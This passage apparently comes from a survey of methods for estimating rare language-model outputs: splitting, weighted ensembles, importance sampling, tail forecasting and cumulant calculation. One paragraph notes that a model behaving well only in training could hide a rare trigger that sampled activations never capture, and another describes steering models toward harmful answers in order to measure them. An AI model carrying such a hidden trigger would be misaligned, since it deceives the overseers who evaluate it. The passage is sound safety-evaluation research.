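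Even with perfect moves, the method would estimate the probability under the fitted distribution, which can differ greatly from the real one in the tails. To test this, Parulekar and Liu varied the Student-t distribution and ran the method on 12 tokens with hexadecimal texts. With 5 degrees of freedom, one estimate was at least a thousand times too low. With 10 degrees of freedom, six were, and with a normal distribution, 11 were. As printed, the formula also spreads the particles about 29% more widely than real activations, because a Student-t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom and a scale of one has a variance of 5/3. This would tend to make estimates too high.

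Poor mixing seems a less likely cause of the large errors, because each level has 900 moves and, in the runs examined, scores became nearly unrelated to their starting values within tens of moves.

The fitted distribution also can't reflect a trigger that is missing from the 65,536 recorded texts. Suppose one text in 100 million contains a phrase that changes the model's behaviour completely. The recorded activations would almost certainly include no example of it, so there would be no information about the phrase for splitting or recombination to use. A model that behaves well only in training could have this kind of trigger.

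The reference values are uncertain too. A token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ appears about four times in 2³² texts, so its reference value has a relative error of 48%. For tokens with 50 to 200 appearances, where the error is at most 14%, splitting still had a lower loss than recombination on all three models at α = 1.5. For tokens with at least 2,000 appearances, recombination did better on the two- and four-layer models. Splitting's advantage is therefore mostly on rare tokens. Nobody has tested this method on a model with more than four layers.

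### Rare prompts for larger models

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies splitting to larger models in a different way. It starts with a list of 200 Gaussian numbers. A fixed formula turns the list into 40 points in a second language model's token embedding space, and the token nearest each point becomes part of the prompt. A small change to the list alters some of the tokens or none, so ordinary subset simulation works. The method needs only the tested model's answers, not its logits or activations.

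They estimated how often a prompt led to an answer of at least 20,000 tokens, using answer length as the score. With both models at a high reasoning setting, the estimate was 1.3 × 10⁻² for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The Claude estimate took 3,700 calls. The same number of independent prompts would produce about one such answer on average.

These prompts are artificial, and replacing the second model changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. Eshra and colleagues therefore present the results as a way to compare models under the same conditions, rather than as failure rates in use. Their average estimates agreed with simple Monte Carlo in the four cases they checked. They acknowledge that their code doesn't correct for tied scores, which can bias the estimate as described earlier.

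### Rare answers to a fixed prompt

Chatbots usually choose each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can lead to many different answers. We can fix the prompt and ask how often the answer is harmful.

Splitting suits this problem well because it needs no Markov chain moves. Two copies of a half-written answer separate as the model continues them, as Kahn and Harris's particles did. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) pause the model at regular intervals and sort the unfinished answers into groups. They copy answers in small groups and remove some from large ones, while keeping each group's total weight the same. If two answers with a combined weight of 0.01 become ten, each new copy has a weight of 0.001. The estimate is exactly unbiased however the groups are chosen.

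The reductions in sample count so far are small. For a 33-million-parameter story model that wrote a toxic continuation about once in 80,000 tries, the best grouping, based on the model's activations, needed about half as many samples as simple Monte Carlo. Grouping by a toxicity classifier's score needed 2.6 times as many. The score predicts poorly early on because an unfinished story often shows no sign of how it will end. Liu and colleagues also tested models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. But their main results for the 8-billion-parameter model cover three harmful behaviours with probabilities of 0.25% to 3.8%, which simple Monte Carlo can measure.

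Importance sampling has saved more samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) steer a model towards harmful behaviour, sample answers from the steered model, and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to write it relative to the steered one. They matched simple Monte Carlo with 10 to 20 times fewer samples and estimated probabilities of around 10⁻⁴ from 500 answers. As with images, this method can miss harmful answers that the steered model rarely writes.

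*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a Markov chain on whole answers. The chain favours answers with a high score for the behaviour of interest, much as the smooth penalty of Tit and colleagues favours images near failure. The experiments measured how readable a small model's stories were, so they don't show how well the method works for harmful answers.

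### Forecasting from smaller samples

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) study how risk grows when a model receives many more prompts than its developers tested. For each test prompt, they measure the probability that the model produces a given output. They then fit the upper tail of these probabilities and extrapolate to a larger number of prompts.

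This method can predict how often prompts will exceed a danger threshold even if no test prompt did. It worked well in experiments, while a log-normal curve fitted to the same data gave forecasts that were far too low, because moderate errors about the most dangerous prompts led to extreme errors in its predicted frequencies. The method assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. It starts from probabilities for individual prompts, which splitting or importance sampling could supply.

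### Estimation without sampling

For some networks, one can calculate a rare output's probability without running the network on random inputs. The simplest case is a single ReLU whose input is normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ. A formula gives its average output as σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ, while estimating that average to within 1% by sampling would take about 21,000 draws.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of calculation to whole networks with Gaussian inputs. The method describes the distribution of values in each layer by its cumulants, which are the mean, the variance and further numbers that capture finer details of the distribution's shape. It calculates how each layer changes the cumulants and gets the estimate from those of the final layer. This can be more accurate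 than simple Monte Carlo with the same amount of computation, including for rare outputs.

The theory covers very wide networks with random weights, and it guarantees accuracy only on average over those weights. Training gives the weights structure that the theory doesn't account for, and a rare failure may depend on that structure. So the method's success on random networks is little evidence that it would work on a trained language model.
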